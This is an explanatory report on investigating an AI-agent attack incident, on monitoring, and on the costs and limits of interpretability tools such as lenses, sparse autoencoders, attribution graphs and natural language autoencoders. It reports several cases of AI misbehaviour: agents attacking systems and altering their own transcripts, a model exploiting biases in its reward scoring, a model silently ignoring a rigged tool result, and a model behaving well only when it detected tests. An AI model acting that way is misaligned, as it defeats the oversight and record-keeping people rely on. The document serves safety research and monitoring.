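The logs discussed so far were accurate, but the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not assume even that. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. For their third visit, OpenAI supplied a wider set, chosen by searching for agents that had accessed the main message board, and this changed their account. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was a name, usually of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

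To check how complete the final set of transcripts was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but held only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because most transcripts were incomplete. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. They never learned why a large number of agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Agents had also altered the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts. Every alteration the investigators found was small, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

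Gaps of this size barely affected the main findings, because hundreds of other agents left evidence of the same events. They would matter far more in an incident with one agent and one decisive action.

Reading the material was harder than collecting it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 3 million each, the set would total about 4 billion tokens covering a single week, twice the example service's daily traffic. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in computing credits, or some $300 per transcript. A strong judge costs about 2 cents per chat. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often buried the important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.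 The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and described one plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped investigate the attack, had also taken part in it. Wijk and colleagues saw no instance of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, so they had to either rely on an unreliable reader or leave almost all of the material unread.

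### Would monitoring have revealed the problem?

OpenAI says in its own report on the incident that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, takes this to mean that the monitoring wasn't running in July and therefore did not fail.

The claim is plausible. In METR's timeline, the first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July and the attack started on 11 July, which left enough time for a warning. The agents were also open in their reasoning, and one reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD!" But OpenAI was testing its monitor on an incident it already understood, and METR's investigators did not check the result because that was outside their remit. Whether a warning would have led anyone to act depends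 on how many false alarms the same monitor raises in an ordinary week. The next set of agents may also write less, and Astra's lower monitorability weakens the kind of evidence that made July's agents easy to catch.

Henry wants more than this. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and he concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had examined its internals. He is right that the investigators relied on what the agents had written, but for this incident that record was probably enough to raise the alarm. A white-box monitor would have helped most to explain why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI responded by monitoring more of what its models write. It now monitors full transcripts of Astra-class models internally, including chains of thought, and applies misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using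 work for customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

Anthropic monitors its models too, and its August risk report argues that severe misalignment pervading a model without anyone's knowledge is very unlikely. The argument relies partly on not having found any, so its strength depends on how likely the company was to find it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic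 withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

That last finding is a problem for anyone outside the company, who sees less of the record than METR did. Anthropic had also asked Claude to review the risk assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company entirely withheld an incident that Claude had judged among the most informative about the model's alignment.

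METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could not inspect the monitoring directly. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October, five days before the review came out, that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Jurkovic and colleagues had started too early to benefit from this access.

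## How do the tools for looking inside a model work, and what do they cost?

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked from text, but white-box tools analyze activations. A text log doesn't contain activations, so someone has to capture them before using these tools.

### Capturing activations

One activation in the example service has 10,000 numbers and takes 20 kB at two bytes a number. Every token has an activation at each of the 100 layers, which makes 2 MB per token. For a day's traffic:

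2 billion tokens × 100 layers × 20 kB = 4 petabytes

This is about 500,000 times the size of the text. A single layer's activations take up 40 terabytes a day, or 5,000 times the size of the text. At ten cents per gigabyte per day, the rate used earlier for the text log, each day's activations from all layers would add $400,000 to the daily bill, while each day's text adds 80 cents. Bulk disk space costs less, but a lower price would reduce both figures by the same proportion. The single-layer ratio is similar for smaller models. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of interpretability tools for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, puts one layer's activations at 4,096 times the size of the text.

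Developers can usually avoid this expense by feeding a stored conversation back into the same model and recording the layers of interest. The replay is much faster than the original conversation because the model processes the finished text all at once instead of token by token. Recording one conversation produces 4 GB of data for all layers or 40 MB for a single layer. The replay requires the exact tokens and parameters, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked for the research model.

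Whether to store activations or recompute them depends on how often someone will use them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They stored theirs because they were training many tools on the same activations. Engineers never go back to most of a log, however. If storage costs a tenth as much as regeneration, storing everything saves money only when they go back to more than a tenth of the conversations, so a developer who examines one in a thousand would spend less by recomputing.

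Sampling also reduces storage. Keeping one layer for 1% of traffic takes 400 GB a day, but a sample that small will often contain no example of a rare failure. Compression can reduce the total further. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) reports that applying a mathematical rotation to activations and then storing them at one byte per number changed the features a tool learned less than running the model at 16-bit precision did. One-byte storage would halve the example service's 4 petabytes, but the result would still be 250,000 times the size of the text.

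A developer can also run a tool while the model is answering and keep only the tool's output. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the tool.

### Lenses

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. A model already does this with its last layer's activation to produce the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

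logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it, W_U is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this gives the token the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that earlier layers store information in the same format as the last one. This is a reasonable approximation late in the model but a poor one early on.

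The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the change of format. It measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the final layer's activations, both at that token and at every later one. These effects form a matrix, called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over token positions and over 1,000 prompts, then apply the result before the usual conversion:

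J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all positions t and t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Averaging across prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in that prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Partway through copying the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at early layers, "nine" at later ones and "seven" later still. A log would contain only the copied sentence. The lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and in its basic form it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token.

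Fitting the Jacobian lens takes a moderate amount of compute, but it only has to be done once. The straightforward method runs one backward pass through the model per prompt for every number in the final activation. For the example model, that is 10,000 passes per prompt, or 10 million for 1,000 prompts. If the prompts average 100 tokens, the passes cover a billion tokens, half as many as the service handles in a day.

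With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, applying the lens to one activation takes about 1.1 billion multiplications. The model takes about 120 billion to process the token, so reading one layer adds about 1% to the computation, and reading all 100 layers would nearly double it. A developer who wants to watch for only 1,000 words can combine the two matrices in advance and keep just the rows for those words, which reduces the added computation for all 100 layers to below 1%. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong, also finds that monitoring with a small dictionary adds very little computation.

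The watchlist makes the lens efficient for detection but not for discovery, because somebody has to choose the words. Without a watchlist, the lens produces 200,000 ranked lists for each 2,000-token conversation, one for each token at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues generally report 25 evenly spaced layers, which would still produce 50,000 lists.

The method is improving quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a version that groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group, and gives little or no weight to groups that produce poor readings. It shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The result is still one matrix per layer, so reading with it takes no more compute than before.

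### Sparse autoencoders

A basic lens is limited to words in the model's vocabulary, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that a model may be able to detect millions of concepts but uses only a few at a time. For example, text about omelettes probably involves eggs and not relativity. An SAE therefore approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. SAEs are attractive for discovery because researchers don't choose the features in advance.

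An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes f, a list of how strongly each feature is present. The decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary entries to produce x̂, an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training tries to minimise the loss, in which the squared term measures how far x̂ is from x and ‖f‖₀ counts the active features. Raising λ makes the list of active features shorter and easier to read, but it also makes the approximation of x rougher.

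In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models, using a variant of this loss that pushes the number of active features toward a chosen target. The SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. The researchers first trained them on text similar to Gemma 3's own training data. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, they then continued training on answers Gemma had written to user prompts from two public datasets.

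In its announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The five Gemma 3 models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the tools are over 20 times as large as the models they inspect. In the example service, 110 petabytes would hold about four weeks of activations from every layer. The announcement doesn't include the amount of computing used. For the 2024 release, which covered the earlier Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind reported storing about 20 pebibytes of activations and using about 15% as much computing as it took to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

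These totals are for a complete public collection, with several SAEs for every layer of every model. A developer investigating one behaviour can start with a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens. For the example model, that means processing as much text as the service handles in four days and storing 160 terabytes of activations from the chosen layer. A million-feature SAE for that layer has 20 billion parameters. SAEs for all 100 layers would have 2 trillion parameters, about 17 times as many as the model itself.

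Storage, at least, has become less of an obstacle. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of activations more often. On Llama-3.1-8B, quality rose quickly with the number of different activations and then levelled off. A 16,000-feature dictionary needed only 20 million different activations out of a training total of 1.28 billion, and a 128,000-feature dictionary needed 160 million. Across their tests, repetition cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss in average quality. If the need keeps growing in proportion to the dictionary, a million features would take about 1.3 billion different activations, which would fill 26 terabytes instead of 160 for one layer of the example model.

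However, average quality is the wrong measure for someone looking for a rare failure. Koriagin and colleagues point out that repetition can't introduce a feature that the stored set lacks. Suppose the example service's failure involves a feature that is active on one token in each failing conversation. Such a feature would appear on one token in 67 million, so a set of 20 million activations from the service's traffic has a 74% chance of missing it. A full set of 1.28 billion would contain about 19 cases, which may still be too few to learn from. Missing the feature would also barely affect the researchers' main quality score, because they calculated it on a million tokens.

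#### Labelling the features

The features of a trained SAE have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers give a language model passages in which the feature is active, and the model generates a short description. To test the description, they give it to a model along with a mix of new passages, and the model predicts which ones should activate the feature. If most of the predictions are correct, the description is probably good.

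EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features from the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving came from checking the labels differently. The older method asked a model to predict a feature's strength at every token, which took about 24,000 tokens of input. EleutherAI asked only whether each passage contained the feature, which took about 800 tokens.

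With the same token counts, GPT-5.6 Luna would label and check a million features for about $400. Doing so for each of the example model's 100 layers would cost about $40,000. Human checking is far more expensive, because spending one minute on each of 1% of those labels would take about 16,700 hours.

Some features are also hard to label this way. EleutherAI describes one that was active on various function words and punctuation marks. Its role was not apparent from the passages, but it made the model more likely to write "she" and "her" next. A labeller given only the input text would miss this, so EleutherAI also gave the labeller a list of the words that the feature promotes.

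A trained SAE takes fairly little computation to run. The encoder of a million-feature SAE adds about 8% to the example model's computation for each layer it reads, and that of a 16,000-feature SAE adds about 0.1%. A probe, which checks for only one property, adds even less. If 100 features are active on a token and each takes six bytes to record, one layer needs 1.2 terabytes of storage a day instead of 40. A developer could keep that record for a few weeks and search it after discovering a new failure, as long as the dictionary includes a relevant feature.

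### Attribution graphs

SAE features describe what is present at one point in the model, while an attribution graph shows how features at different points combined to produce a particular output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one in several steps.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it uses a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at once, but it imitates the outputs of the model's feed-forward networks instead of copying an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward network and of every later one. Replacing those networks with the transcoder produces a replacement model, whose parts are easier to interpret than the original's.

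The replacement doesn't always behave like the original, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make the two agree exactly. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the original model computed. With these in place, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect of feature s on feature t = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

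The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace back from the output token to the features that promoted it, then to the features that promoted those, until they reach the words of the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning removes about 90% of the features while keeping about 80% of the explanation, and typically leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

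In one example, a small model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and correctly wrote "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path led to features for writing that word's first letter, and those features fed a feature for writing "DAG". The word "National" had little direct influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the model's attention patterns. Their method doesn't explain those patterns, because it holds them fixed.

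Training the transcoder takes the most computing. Each feature can write to many layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Spread evenly over the example model's 100 layers, that many features would need about 15 trillion decoder parameters, more than 120 times as many as the model itself. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Open tools have also not yet reached the scale of the largest models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents what its developers believe was the first open-source code for training a cross-layer transcoder on a model of about a billion parameters. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a library for producing the graphs, has been tested by its developers on models of up to 14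 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues note that simpler transcoders, which cover one layer each, need less computing and still give useful results.

People's time is a harder limit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for one prompt, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. At three hours each, the example service's 30 daily failures would take 90 hours, and each graph would explain only one token of the answer. The failing conversations are also much longer than tens of words. Anthropic suggested in March 2025 that AI might help people interpret the graphs, and models have become far more capable since then, so the hours per graph may well have fallen. For now, attribution graphs suit failures that someone has already found and considers worth the time to explain.

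### Natural language autoencoders

The outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs need a trained researcher to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt, which asks for a description of it. It writes a few short paragraphs.
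- The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from.

Training tries to make the reconstruction as close as possible. If h is the activation and z is the verbalizer's description of it:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reasoning is that if another model can rebuild an activation from its description, the description must have captured much of what the activation contains.

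The reconstructor learns by comparing its prediction with the true activation and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a series of words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts in the same way. In the version for open models, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor predicts the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

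The loss does not require readable English. To get it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages of text, telling it to focus on what a model reading the passage would use to predict the next words. They trained both copies on these summaries before starting reinforcement learning, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

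The NLA's descriptions are easy to read. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and rhymed it with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the method expensive, though training and running it cost very different amounts. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, which is about $1,700 at an assumed $3 an hour. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the example model would need about 2,600 processor-hours, or $7,700, plus the initial training on summaries. The researchers warn that training may become prohibitive for frontier models, which can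 be far larger than the example model. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer, so a poor choice of layer can mean training another autoencoder.

Running an NLA on all the traffic is much more expensive. At an assumed 300 generated tokens per activation:

2 billion activations × 300 tokens = 600 billion generated tokens a day

This covers every token at a single layer and is 300 times the service's entire traffic. It would cost $3 million a day at $5 per million generated tokens, the price of Claude Haiku 4.5. Having Claude Fable 5.2 read all the text would cost $22,400. With the figure Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give, about 500 tokens per activation, the NLA would cost $5 million a day.

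They therefore picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses when checking a transcript for signs that it suspected a test. For a conversation on the example service, this means generating 15,000 tokens, 7.5 times the length of the conversation. That costs 7.5 cents per conversation, or $75,000 a day for all of them. The sample can also miss the relevant passage. If that passage is 20 tokens long in a conversation of 2,000, a sample of 50 has only a 40% chance of including any of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem on a blackmail test. The model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the NLA detected the suspicion less often than it appeared in the text, apparently because those remarks took up only a small part of a long response.

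An NLA costs much less to use after another method has narrowed the search. Reading every token of the example service's 30 daily failures would cost $90. Reading all of the roughly 124 conversations left after filtering by two judge models, in the more optimistic of the earlier calculations, would cost about $370. Agents' transcripts are more expensive, and reading a single one with 200,000 tokens in full would cost $300. The researchers consider reading every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

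### One-off costs, running costs and expert time

The table brings together the estimates for the example model. The running costs are for one conversation of 2,000 tokens.

| Tool | One-off work for each new model | Running cost | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | About 1% extra computing per layer | Reading word lists |
| Jacobian lens | Computing comparable to half a day's traffic | About 1% extra per layer, far less with a watchlist | Reading word lists or choosing words to watch |
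| SAE, one layer, a million features | Running the model on 8 billion tokens, training 20 billion parameters, about $400 for labels | About 8% extra computing | Checking labels and interpreting features |
| Attribution graph | Training a transcoder with up to 15 trillion parameters | One graph for each output token studied | A few hours per short prompt |
| NLA, one layer | About 2,600 processor-hours, plus initial training | $3 for every token, 7.5 cents for 50 | Checking claims by other methods |

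White-box tools differ widely in the resources they need. The lenses are practical to run on all traffic, as are small SAEs once someone has trained them. Attribution graphs and full NLA readings are practical only for a small number of chosen cases.

Using the tools in sequence can also save expert time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers then used an attribution graph, a slower method, to test this specific hypothesis rather than to search for one, and the graph supported it.

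When a developer trains a new model, it has to repeat the one-off work of preparing these tools, but not always all of it. McDougall and colleagues started the SAEs for Gemma's chat models from those for the base models, which made training faster and more stable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA trained on one version of a model generally worked on other versions fine-tuned from the same base, though they did not study this carefully. A developer that only adjusts an existing model can therefore probably reuse much of its earlier work. A model trained from scratch has new parameters and activations, so its developer would have to fit the Jacobian lens again and train new SAEs, transcoders and NLAs.

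## How much of a very large model do these tools explain?

How much these tools explain depends on what counts as an explanation. Suppose a tool describes an activation as "a question about dates from an annoyed user". A researcher can check how much of the activation the description accounts for, whether the model behaves the same when an activation rebuilt from the description replaces the original, or whether the description correctly predicts what happens on new text. A tool can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

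### Three ways to score an explanation

The usual score for how much of an activation a tool accounts for is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of activations from their mean

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8 on fraction of variance explained, where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Because the errors are squared, these scores make the reconstructions look more accurate than they are. At 0.8, the typical error is √0.2, or about 45%, of an activation's typical distance from the mean, and at 0.6 it is about 63%.

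Researchers test whether the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour by putting it back into the model, running the remaining layers and measuring how much the loss increases. The loss is the error in predicting the next token, which training is designed to reduce. They test prediction by checking whether a description written from one set of passages is also accurate for another set.

A high FVE guarantees neither of the other two. Suppose the example model corrupts a file only when one direction in its activations is strong, and that direction carries 0.1% of the variance. A reconstruction that leaves it out can have an FVE of 0.999 without revealing the failure. The loss has a similar weakness, because researchers average it over ordinary text. If an explanation worked perfectly on ordinary conversations but doubled the loss on the 3 in 100,000 that fail, the average loss would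 rise by only 0.003%.

The NLA results also show that different measures can rank models differently. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions reveal information known to be present. The models differ in too many ways for this to be a clean comparison. Within a single training run, FVE and the test scores rose together, but some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test. Over the same training, the descriptions became less well written, and their rate of false claims stayed about the same.

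In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs on how well they reconstructed activations with few features. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

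### Missing features and wrong labels

An SAE's reconstruction error can be measured, although nobody can interpret what it contains. A missing feature is harder to notice, because when no feature for a concept ever becomes active, the concept may be absent from the model or only from the SAE's dictionary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these coverage gaps as unpredictable, and they found one in a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for one of the model's trained habits, putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected these habits, a biased scoring system. In earlier work on the same kind of model, an SAE was useful when its training text included the documents that had taught the model about these biases, but a developer looking for an unknown failure doesn't know which documents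 to include.

Labels can be wrong even when the dictionary has a relevant feature. *DECODE* (2026) examines errors in automated labelling. One source of error is feature absorption, where a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, and a different feature activates instead.

Absorption can arise because SAE training favours activating few features at once. Suppose an SAE has one feature for European capitals and another for Lisbon. It could activate both when the text mentions Lisbon. But if the Lisbon feature already includes the direction for "European capital", it can represent both concepts alone, so training favours leaving the general feature inactive. A labeller given passages about Paris, Rome and Vienna will still label the general feature "European capitals", and a test on a few dozen passages will probably confirm that label. A monitor that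 relied on the feature would then miss these mentions of Lisbon.

As *DECODE* points out, such features look coherent in isolation, so checking them one at a time does not reveal the problem. An auditor has to compare related features, which is feasible because each feature has a direction in activation space and related ones often lie close together. Comparing each of a million features with its ten nearest neighbours would take ten million checks. This would cost about $4,000 for one layer of the example model if each check cost as much as labelling a feature, but deciding which exceptions matter is harder than running the checks.

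### Attribution graphs work on some prompts

An attribution graph has these problems and a few more, because its correction terms, fixed attention patterns and pruned features all represent computation that it doesn't explain.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Studying the example service's 30 daily failures would take 90 hours and, at that rate, produce seven or eight satisfying explanations, or about one per 12 hours of work. This estimate is generous because the failing conversations are far longer than the prompts the researchers studied.

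The researchers themselves also judged what counted as "satisfying". A graph can look convincing and still be wrong, so they test it by suppressing or strengthening the features it highlights and checking whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts. If it does, that is good evidence for the features they tested on that prompt, but little evidence about the prompts whose graphs they could not interpret.

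### What an NLA gets wrong

NLAs produce a readable description for almost any activation, so their gaps are less obvious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the model's input text and found false claims at a substantial rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, an NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the input text, and claims about its general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

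They also generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each passage, counted how many contained each claim in the final description, and found that true claims were more likely to recur. This supports their practice of looking for recurring themes, at least as a guard against random inventions, which are unlikely to repeat. The practice protects less against systematic mistakes, because the same verbalizer reads every token and neighbouring activations are similar.

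Another check is to delete a claim from the description and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers also looked for hidden codes, since the two halves of an NLA could in principle exchange information that people can't read. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

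None of this directly checks claims about what the model believes. Unlike a claim that a passage mentions a king, a claim that the model thinks it is being tested can't be checked against the text. The researchers instead rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion less often or equally often on all eleven tests. They conclude that the measure moves in the right direction but is not calibrated. If it flags suspicion in 20% of transcripts, the model doesn't necessarily believe it is being tested 20% of the time.

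They also tested whether a description captured something the model used. In the rhyming example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the NLA's description, along with related words. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model dropped the rabbit rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. So the description contained part of the model's plan, but not all of it.

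Whether an NLA finds anything can depend on the layer it is trained on. For the model that exploited scoring biases, an NLA trained just before the midpoint detected the idea of a biased scoring system, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the general idea. A developer won't usually know the best layer in advance, and training an NLA on every layer of the example model would cost about $770,000 by the earlier estimate, excluding the initial training on summaries.

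An incomplete and partly false description can still lead to the right cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the model began to answer. The prompt mentioned vodka, but changing this to champagne made no difference. Because the references to Russian were so persistent, the researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

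### When several explanations fit

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the scientists had tested many regions without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that AI research has the same problem. Several common methods, including SAEs and probes, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random.

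In a large dictionary, many features can appear to match a concept by coincidence. If a meaningless feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to match some concept, a million such features will produce about 1,000 apparent discoveries. A sensible precaution is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and count the apparent discoveries. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

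They also ask whether the evidence could ever single out one explanation. Take a tiny activation with two numbers, (2, 2), computed while a model reads about a red square. One dictionary might have "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1):

(2, 2) = 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1)

Another might have one feature for "red square":

(2, 2) = 2 × (1, 1)

Both reconstructions are perfect. The way researchers train SAEs favours the one with a single feature, but that isn't evidence about how the model uses the numbers. An experiment might distinguish between them. If later layers treat colour and shape separately, reducing the first number should change what the model writes about colour but not what it writes about shape. In a model with millions of possible features, though, many explanations will fit the results of every experiment anyone has run.

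Competing explanations matter less for fixing a failure than for understanding the model. If two explanations of the Russian answers both lead to the same faulty training examples, a developer can remove those examples without deciding which explanation is right. But the choice matters a great deal to anyone using an explanation to argue that a model is safe in untested situations, because the explanations may predict different behaviour there.

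### Can anyone explain a whole model?

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. He described the goal as something like a very accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and thought researchers might reach that goal before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once saw a small chance that interpretability would turn out to be enormously important, and now sees a large chance that it will be moderately important. Nanda thinks models are too complex and messy for anyone to guarantee that one isn't deceptive, but that a partial understanding still helps with testing, monitoring and investigating incidents. Nanda adds that no other approach offers such guarantees either.

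In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on tasks with a clear result. The team considered near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, but did not rule it out or say that others should stop trying. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Sonnet had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, without needing to explain the rest of the model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

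Critics of the change disagreed with the team and with each other. One objected that choosing research for its expected impact discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries, and pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their work would make possible. Another thought the retreat was overdue and the original programme's failure had been foreseeable. Some defended the team, arguing that most progress comes from modest steps.

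The point about curiosity is a good reason to keep working on full explanation, but it isn't evidence that results will come soon. A developer who has to decide whether to release a model next month can't wait for them.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons given for the change concern what safety work now needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Real incidents also raise questions about what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The new priorities therefore reflect confidence that partial understanding is useful, as well as doubt that complete understanding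 is achievable.

Twenty months is too short to refute Amodei's prediction. But two of the teams best placed to fully explain a frontier model have not done so, and they no longer make it their main goal.

### Single neurons may be easier to read than researchers thought

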